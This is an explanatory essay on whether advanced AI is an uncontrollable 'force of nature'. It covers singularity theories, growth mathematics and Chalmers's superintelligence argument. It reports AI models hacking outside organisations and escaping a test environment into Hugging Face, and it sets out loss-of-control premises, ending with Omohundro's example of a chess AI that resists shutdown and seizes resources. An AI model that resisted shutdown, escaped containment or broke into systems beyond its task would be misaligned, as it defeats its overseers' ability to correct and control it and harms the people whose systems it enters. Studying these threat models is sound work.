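# Is advanced AI a force of nature beyond human rules? What the technological singularity would mean

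## What it means to call AI a force of nature

Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) contains an early and often repeated description of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as something beyond human rules. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that the change that followed would be a "throwing-away of all the human rules" and a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and he called it "the Singularity". Other writers have since used the word to mean several different things, and some heads of AI companies have said since 2025 that the singularity has begun. Broadly, the term refers to a point at which technological change, usually through machine intelligence, exceeds people's ability to predict or control it.

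Vinge based his argument on speed. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection works, because each solution has to be tried in the real world. People can try solutions in their heads first, which is thousands of times faster. A greater-than-human intelligence would be faster still, and it could work on creating even more intelligent minds. Vinge defined the singularity as the point at which people must discard their old models and "a new reality rules". He thought it might come about through AI, but also through computer networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people whose brains biologists had improved.

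The word "rules" is less clear than the quotation suggests. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium, has "all the previous rules" instead of "all the human rules" and qualifies the sentence with "from the human point of view". In both versions, the surrounding remarks concern prediction. He writes that things people expected in a million years, if ever, would arrive in the next century. So "rules" seems to mean expectations about how the world works at least as much as laws or moral norms. Reading the line as a claim that AI will be above the law goes beyond what he wrote.

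Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the event, but he compared it to an avalanche that people set off. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things," he wrote. In his view, people start the event and are free to set the initial conditions so that it does less harm, although he admitted that the right nudge may be hard to identify. The comparison suits his purpose because nobody can steer a moving avalanche, but ski patrols deliberately start small ones with explosives when the slope is empty. People who quote only his phrase "beyond any hope of control," which describes the event once it is under way, leave out his view that people can influence it beforehand.

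### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's essay. Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958) recalls a conversation with von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's one-sentence account does not say which of the two men used the word, and it does not mention thinking machines. Vinge noticed this omission and concluded that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

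In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from John von Neumann*, von Neumann argued that suppressing particular obnoxious technologies would not help. He thought the parts of technology and their underlying sciences were so intertwined that only "a total elimination of all technological progress" would be enough.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided "that the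 machine is docile enough to tell us how to ...".

Good said little about the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, remarking only that it was curious how seldom anyone raised the point outside science fiction. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought the machine could be more valuable than any human genius, but granted that its value might instead be negative and that the human race might become redundant. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway process but avoided its worst consequences. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

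### Models, agents and superintelligence

Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what writers now call a superintelligence, a possible future AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term "AI" also covers many present-day systems. Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and lists under it programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, match photographs of faces and generate text. The current argument over whether AI is a force of nature is mostly about large language models, which generate text, and the systems that companies build on them.

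An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and a program shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Further training rewards the kinds of answer the developers want. Good expected something similar, a large artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. The developers choose the data, the method and the rewards, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that even the most advanced models still fail in ways that are unpredictable and hard to fix, and this lack of direct control is one reason. A finished model is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer and gives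 it an input.

An AI agent is a model that somebody has connected to tools and set running in a loop. A person gives it a task and leaves most of the steps to the model. The model produces a step, such as a web search or a command to a computer, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then produces the next step, and the loop continues until the task is done or somebody halts the program. An agent that takes several hundred steps unwatched has much more room to do things its user did not ask for than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

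### How far the comparison holds

A storm or a flood has no aims. Water runs downhill according to physical law, whether or not there is a town at the bottom, and commands don't affect it. But people can forecast floods and guard against them. They build levees, issue warnings and decide who may build on the flood plain. Planning rules save lives because they apply to the builders, even though they can't apply to the flood.

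People who use the image tend to leave out that last part. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that a tsunami was coming and was "so close we can see it on the horizon", Futurism reported. Peggy Noonan's *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami* imagines the public on a beach, watching the wave and thinking "We can't stop it". CBN's *Funny how Science Fiction keeps becoming reality* calls AI "a force of nature shaping economies, power and human relevance itself".

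Sara Goudarzi (2023) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that humans have little control over a tsunami, whereas companies choose to release AI and keep improving it, including companies whose own staff voice the gravest fears. Amodei's later conduct supports her. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report by Alex Veiga (2026), he said in September 2026 that the industry needed to slow down, which makes sense only if people are driving AI's development.

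A second problem with the comparison is that calling AI a self-directed force of nature attributes aims to it while grouping it with things that have none. Vinge's essay contains both pictures, the avalanche and the beings who would stand to humans as humans stand to rabbits, and they call for different precautions. A levee works because a river does not deliberately look for weak spots, but a wall of the same height may do little against an opponent that does. The pictures also differ in predictability. Meteorologists can predict a storm because the laws behind it stay the same, while Vinge's singularity is by definition the point at which the old models stop working.

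Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, propose "feral" as a better image. They use the word for something once tame that slips out of control and becomes worse than wild, like the imported goats that destroyed the vegetation of islands. This image has the merit of reminding readers that people made AI, just as people brought the goats. It is still a metaphor, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people describe AI as if it had a mind, cautions against taking any metaphor for a literal or complete description.

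The choice of image matters because people act on it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the field's vocabulary, argues that loose metaphors now shape what people expect about responsibility and risk. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds nature imagery in an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who describes the history of computing as humanity learning to "melt sand" and ending up with AI. The paper argues that this account makes AI look like a natural development and hides the choices behind it.

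Lawmakers have drawn practical conclusions from this view of AI as a force of nature. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses often suggested AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause or curb it were not feasible. The study compares this with a remark by Michael Rothschild, who believed capitalism was inevitable and said that being for or against a natural phenomenon is "a waste of time and mental energy".

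### Five claims in one phrase

The phrase "force of nature" packs together at least five claims about AI:

1. AI progress runs away. Good's chain of machines that design better machines is the classic example.
2. The AI directs itself, which means that it acts on ends, or chooses means, that no person set or approved. An agent "goes rogue", as Veiga explains the expression, when it acts beyond the task it was given; in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.
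3. Nobody can control it: people cannot set what it does, correct it or shut it down. In September 2026, as Veiga reports, Amodei warned that without more work on safeguards a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months.
4. Nobody can stop its development. "AI is inevitable and there is no way to stop it," said Mo Gawdat, formerly of Google X, in an interview that Digital Today summarised.
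5. Human rules do not apply to it. A criminal chief executive can go to prison, and a columnist in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) asks what the equivalent would be for an AI.

None of these implies any of the others. A storm is beyond control but has no aims. A criminal who evades the police for years has aims but is still subject to the law he breaks. Good hoped for a docile machine, which would combine runaway progress with control. The hacking models chose means that nobody had approved. Even so, current systems are below the level that could enable a loss of control, though they show early signs of the relevant capabilities, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report as summarised in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026).

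People can sometimes govern a technology they cannot stop. Ravetz and colleagues give the example of printing, which escaped the purposes of its early users and fed the Reformation and then political revolt. Printing continued, but in England the crown drew the vernacular Bible into the service of the state, and King James commissioned the version that carries his name. "The rules do not apply to it" can also be true in a rather harmless sense. For example, no court can find a dog guilty, but many laws apply to its owner.

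The claims are related in practice. For example, faster progress would leave less time to find and fix faults in the methods for controlling AI. But this connection has to be argued for, and evidence that AI systems sometimes act on their own is not by itself evidence that nobody can stop companies from building them.

There are three main views on these claims. The first is that a superhuman AI would pursue its own ends, and people could neither correct it nor switch it off. The second is that the natural force is the development of technology, which competition and selection drive forward whatever any single company, government or machine is trying to do. The third is that AI is "not an autonomous force", as Virginia Dignum puts it in *The AI Paradox* (2026), but a set of systems that people create, deploy and govern.

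## What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, and writers on technology have given it several other meanings that do not fit together well. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all used it to describe the present. Whether they are right depends on which meaning they intended, and at least one meant something much milder than Vinge did.

### The word in mathematics and physics

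In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value. The function 1/x, for example, equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it has no value when x is 0.

Physicists use "singularity" for a place where a theory stops giving usable answers. The standard example is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts infinite density. Most physicists take this to mean that the theory fails there and that they need a better one.

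A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary some distance from the centre that people often confuse with the singularity. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, but light from inside it never gets out, so nobody outside can see what happens there, and anyone who crosses it cannot come back. Eden (2016) traces the technological use of "singularity" to black holes more than to mathematics in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank. Eden uses the horizon to explain the supposed break in history, saying that people can no more foresee events after superintelligence arrives than they can look into a black hole.

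At the horizon, one can neither see ahead nor turn back, but outside physics one of these limits can exist without the other. A driver in thick fog, for example, cannot see the road but can still brake. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) illustrates the inability to turn back by comparing a society that develops AI to a spaceship near a horizon, which might escape in principle but lacks the engines to do it.

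### Growth that becomes infinite

Whether growth leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. A simple equation shows this:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I stands for the capability of AI systems on some scale, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent p expresses how much existing capability speeds up further progress. When p is 1, growth is proportional to what is already there, as with compound interest. Below 1 the feedback is weaker than that, and above 1 it is stronger. Suppose that I starts at 1 and that k is 0.5 a year:

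| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The exact solutions are (1 + t/4)² for p = 0.5, e^(t/2) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for p = 1.5. The last has a singularity at t = 4, where the bottom of the fraction reaches zero.

The difference comes from the doubling times. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 1.17 years and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. With p = 1, which is exponential growth, every doubling takes about 1.39 years, and after forty years I would be about 485 million, which is still finite. Exponential growth therefore has no singularity, however fast it is, so exponential progress in AI would not by itself be a mathematical reason to expect one.

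Any value of p above 1 eventually gives an infinity, but the date depends heavily on the value, from 20 years with p = 1.1 to 200 years with p = 1.01. The three columns of the table are also hard to tell apart in the first year, so a short and noisy record of progress is poor evidence about whether a singularity lies ahead, let alone when.

Hutter quotes a well-known informal argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made in 1996 for a value of p well above 1. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling should take two years of their working time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one calendar year, the third takes six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This corresponds to p = 2 in the equation.

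The argument assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of research. If each doubling requires more than the last, the series still adds up to a finite time as long as the amount rises by less than a factor of two each time. If it exactly doubles each time, the faster researchers only just keep pace and growth is exponential.

Hutter reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in some observable quantity in a finite time. He expects the laws of physics to prevent a strict singularity, but adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate one. He uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, which doesn't require an infinite change.

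He also gives an example in which the infinity depends entirely on the choice of scale. In a world that consists only of chess, perfect play scores 1 and the best program at time t scores t, so the best score rises steadily to 1. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − I) instead, where I is the old score, a program at 0.9 scores 10 and one at 0.99 scores 100. The best score now goes to infinity as t approaches 1, even though the programs play no differently. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, and his example is a good reason to ask anyone who forecasts unlimited intelligence what their scale measures.

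### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The best-known test of a singularity in a fitted curve used population, which is easier to count than intelligence. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) observed that most populations level off as they become crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. They suspected that people were different. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at protecting itself and improving its living conditions, and would then grow faster still.

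The three authors worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the growth equation above, p is about 2. The formula becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

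The formula gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the real number was roughly 3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. But it gives about 27 billion for 2020 and about 200 billion for the start of 2026, whereas the real population passed 8 billion only in 2022 and is now around 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). When the day came, Gibbs wrote that many countries were worrying about falling birth rates.

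Population growth was already changing when the paper came out, and its rate peaked in the early 1960s. Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The demographer Dean Spears told the magazine that the boom came mostly from keeping children alive. Child mortality can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them, so the feedback the formula depended on was temporary.

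The formula itself gave reasons to doubt it. It implies that the population's doubling time is about half the time left until doomsday, which Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) calculates as five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time fell below that limit in the spring of 2025, well before the date when it predicts an infinite population. The formula also fails for the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues themselves calculated that it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it.

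Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, stresses that their paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its discussion turns to how people might limit their numbers. Von Foerster and colleagues called the mechanism for doing this a "peoplo-stat" and thought it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 value. The Week notes that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 value. Cohen's complaint that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children is a fair criticism of the formula, but it is less fair to the whole paper, which discusses lowering the birth rate.

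Other fitted curves have had similar trouble. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that the same method, applied to world economic output for the years 1 to 1973, would have predicted that the economy would become infinite on 23 July 2005. That curve has the same shape as the p = 1.5 case in the table. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) refits the population record and moves the singular year to 2030, but argues that the population will peak then instead, which is another extrapolation that nobody can check yet.

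A mathematical appendix to *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows one way such a curve can mislead. It derives von Foerster's formula as an approximation to a more general growth equation, and the approximation holds only while the feedback is weak. The feedback is strong near the singular date, so the formula is least reliable there, where it gives its most dramatic result.

A singularity in a fitted curve gives a date by which the curve must have stopped describing the real quantity. The world's population left the curve more than thirty years before that date, and the curve gave no hint of what would happen instead. This happened even though the formula matched two thousand years of data with a typical error of 7%, and the reported extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last observation. But the population has nearly tripled since 1960, so its failure to reach infinity does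 not show that the growth was unimportant. Similarly, an AI progress curve that rises to infinity is weak evidence for a singularity, and the impossibility of reaching infinity is equally weak evidence that progress will be slow.

### Three meanings in writing about technology

Most people who talk about a technological singularity do not mean an infinite quantity. Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and distinguished a modest core claim from a stronger one in each.

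**Accelerating change** is the meaning he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next few decades to bring as much change as the last few will be surprised. The stronger claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil put human-level AI at around 2029 and the merging of people and computers at around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Since an exponential curve has no singular point, 2045 is a date by which Kurzweil expects the accumulated change to be very large. Hutter warns readers to be wary of how Kurzweil selected the data for his charts.

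Vinge uses "singularity" to mean **a horizon of prediction**. The core claim is that minds smarter than human ones would make the future different in kind from anything gadgets alone could produce. The stronger claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, so you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do.

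The chess example supports a weaker claim. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will beat an amateur. Hutter likewise thinks some general features of a world full of superhuman AI systems would be predictable. For example, systems that acquired more computing power would tend to spread at the expense of the rest.

**An intelligence explosion** is the sense of "singularity" that comes from Good. The core claim extends the feedback loop he described to any technology that improves on human intelligence. The stronger claim is that each improvement would set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Superintelligence would then arrive quickly, before progress reached physical limits. The comparison fits partly because a chain reaction never becomes infinite, but does its damage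 before the material blows apart and ends it.

In Yudkowsky's view, the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. The strong version of Vinge's view implies that this forecast is impossible, because it requires outguessing a mind cleverer than any human. The strong version of Good's view implies that the forecast predicts far too little progress, because machines would by then be doing the research at machine speed. Yudkowsky found it annoying when people mixed the three views together, and more annoying when they kept none of them, only a vague idea that something apocalyptic was coming.

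Eden tried to find what the accounts have in common. The definition in a 2013 collection he co-edited has two parts, an acceleration and a discontinuity, and assumes superintelligence. His 2016 report lists superintelligence as a third part. The writers differ on what accelerates. For Good it is intelligence, for Kurzweil it is the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson it is economic growth. The discontinuity is a turning point in human history, after which life as people know it does not continue.

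This frame is useful because it requires a speaker to specify what is growing. It also exposes a gap in many arguments, since an accelerating quantity does not by itself produce a break in history. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence is coming, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier increases in complexity on the cosmic scale.

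Breaks can also occur without anything going to infinity. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth was exponential within each period, and the breaks came when the rate changed. Hanson argued that superhuman AI might bring another change, with the economy doubling every month or even every week.

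Eden also distinguishes a singularity in which AI systems become superintelligent from one in which people do, by merging with technology. Writers often describe the first as a threat and the second as a kind of liberation. The question of whether AI is a force outside human rules concerns only the first.

### What people inside and outside would see

Hutter argues that even if an intelligence explosion happened, it might not look like one to anybody. He imagines a society of software minds, the "insiders", running on ever faster computers. Ordinary humans, the "outsiders", watch at their normal biological speed.

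Suppose first that the computers take up a fixed amount of matter and become more efficient. For a while the outsiders could record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, falling further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only rough statistical properties, such as heat. The insiders would also have good reason to compress their information to save memory, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter suggests the process might end up resembling a black hole seen from a safe distance and seem like "another interesting physical, rather than societal, phenomenon".

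In his other case, the insiders expand by turning more and more matter into computers. The outsiders would then have to compete with them for resources, and would probably lose. They could flee only until the expansion became too fast to outrun.

If the computers sped up the whole virtual world evenly, minds and surroundings together, life would feel normal to the insiders, except that the outside world would appear to slow down. If the speed-up were strong enough to have a mathematical singularity, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite stretch of outside time. Hutter points out that this reverses what happens at a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the singularity after a finite time by her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never cross the horizon.

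If the insiders instead used the extra computing power to add more minds of the same kind, no individual would become more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter thinks it is unclear how far that can go. He concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. He acknowledges that the scenarios are caricatures, since a real society of this kind would contain many sorts of minds, both fast and slow.

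In the first scenario, a process full of aims and plans could look like a force of nature, such as the weather, simply because humans were too slow to follow it. They would be wrong to conclude that nothing in it was pursuing a goal.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman of OpenAI said on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But Altman uses the word to mean a gentle change. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this meaning with Kurzweil's and summarises a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", in which Altman argued that the transformation would be gradual and that each new capability would soon become routine. This meaning is closest to accelerating change, with people still in control and daily life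 still seeming normal.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances in AI, including the Hugging Face incident. He had been making the same claim since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, because AI "is already superhuman at many things". His reason only partly appeals to superintelligence, since a system can be superhuman at some things, as pocket calculators have been at arithmetic for decades, and poor at others.

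Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the approach has begun but the event is still ahead. Axios reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential". Taken literally, this term is more modest because an exponential curve has no singularity.

Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is close to Good's meaning. It reports that AI systems are automating parts of AI research, but that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. The industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would repeatedly build better successors with little human guidance.

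Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman directly in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take Vinge's singularity to require that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself, and they argue that current systems do neither. Vinge also allowed for a singularity through enhanced human beings, but the two machine conditions are the ones that matter for AI.

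On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter argue that a model's numbers do not change while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. To make it smarter, people have to start another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. They grant that models help, for example by generating training data, but always within a process that people began.

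This argument is a good answer to anyone who imagines a chatbot rewriting itself. It is weaker against Good, whose machines design better machines and need not alter themselves. On his account, a frozen model that could design and train its successor would be enough. The second half of the argument, that people still start and run the process, is what counts against Altman, but that could change.

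Riemer and Peter also argue that no single scale of intelligence applies to both humans and machines. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they conclude that the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. Good's definition does not need a single scale, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and one can check each activity separately. Current systems do not meet that definition, since they still fail at some tasks that children can do.

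Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, used another standard when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived. By his standard, it would involve people losing control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were trying to complete a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

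Quiroz-Gutierrez finds Altman's gradual version problematic because each new capability can count as a further sign that the singularity has arrived. It is hard to think of an advance that would count against this version. A version that predicts a sharp break is easier to disprove, because people could look for the break and fail to find it.

### The meaning that the force-of-nature claim needs

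Accelerating change gives little support to the idea that AI is outside human rules. Technology could accelerate for decades while companies made every important decision and governments regulated those companies. A horizon beyond which people cannot predict events does not put AI outside human rules either, since people can often stop things they cannot predict. An amateur can switch off a chess computer without knowing what it will play next.

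An intelligence explosion comes closer to being a force of nature, because machines would replace people as the source of progress. Even so, Good hoped that the machines would be docile. The explosion would be a force of nature only if it needed nothing that people could withhold, such as chips, electricity or the decision to start the next training run, and if people could not halt or redirect it. It would then be an event horizon in the other sense of the term, a point of no return.

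The description doesn't require anything to become infinite. An AI that stopped improving at some level well above human ability would fit it if people could no longer correct the AI or turn it off. Altman doesn't claim such a loss of control in his account of a gentle singularity, and Musk's remark about superhuman skills doesn't establish one. Jackson's standard is the closest of those that people applied in 2026, and by his account the models at Hugging Face did not meet it.

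## The view that superhuman AI would escape human control

No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, so people who expect one to do so have to argue for it. They argue first that machines will become far more capable than people, and then that such machines would have aims of their own and the means to pursue them against human wishes. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made the argument about capability more careful by restating Good's intelligence explosion as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

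### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each carries the condition that no "defeater", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, intervenes:

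1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, loosely understood.

Chalmers chose these loose time limits on purpose. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on whether a machine is conscious or truly understands anything.

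The *equivalence premise* is that people will build AI that matches human intelligence. Chalmers's main reason is that the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws. People should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers 2012), which answers 26 commentaries on the paper, gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. Two of the commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, had pointed out that human intelligence might be an extraordinary fluke. However unlikely it was, people would still find that it had evolved on their planet, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to observe the result.

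The *extension premise* is that human-level AI would soon lead to something better. Whether it holds depends on how people build the first such system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, since making the copy more exact wouldn't make it more intelligent. But developers can nearly always improve a program or a learning method. Companies build today's models through machine learning, so the premise fits them better than it would fit copied brains.

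The *amplification premise* is that AI+ would soon lead to AI++. This is Good's chain of machines that design better machines, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain stays below 22%, however many generations follow.

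Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence for a rule that has to hold through dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion.

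A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It may be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or a motive, such as a decision by people or by an AI+ not to build a successor. Some things that might prevent superintelligence are not defeaters. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, for example, would instead make the amplification premise false.

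Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Still, his argument allows for people deciding not to build superintelligence, so it is more cautious than Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can.

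### The missing premises

Chalmers's premises do not mention what an AI++ would want. A superintelligence that only answered questions would satisfy his conclusion, and so would one that devoted itself to human welfare. He lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible results, as well as an end to the human race. To get from superintelligence to a loss of control, the argument needs at least four more premises:

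1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Almost any goal gives an intelligent system reason to keep running, gain resources and resist changes to itself. This is instrumental convergence.
3. Developers cannot reliably give a superintelligence goals that would make it accept correction.
4. A superintelligence that resisted correction would succeed.

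Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his wording in full. Under this thesis, a superintelligent machine could spend its existence counting grains of sand. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. Chalmers made a related point in Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, saying that all the human minds that have ever existed are "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds.

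The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a real superintelligence is to have a harmful goal. That likelihood depends on how developers choose goals, which they don't do at random. The thesis's role in the argument is to counter the reassuring idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good simply because it was intelligent.

Chalmers traces that thought to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". David Hume, however, held that reason does not settle what a being should value. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. He thinks that disaster would follow if a powerful AI had the wrong values. For example, if an AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, he would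 not expect humans to survive in the long run.

### A chess machine that resists the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea behind instrumental convergence in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. It depends on the difference between a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a step towards something else. For example, people with very different final goals often share the instrumental goal of having money. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) lists self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources as instrumental goals that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably have whatever its final goal was.

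Müller and Cannon retell one of Omohundro's examples, in which a computer has the goal of playing chess as well as possible. After much self-improvement, the machine works out that more computing power would help it play better. That takes electricity, so it has reason to secure the supply. It also has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because then it couldn't play. It might study the psychology of its opponents. In the extreme case, it might conclude, without hating people or fearing death, that the safest course is to take all the energy for itself or to kill everyone who might interfere.

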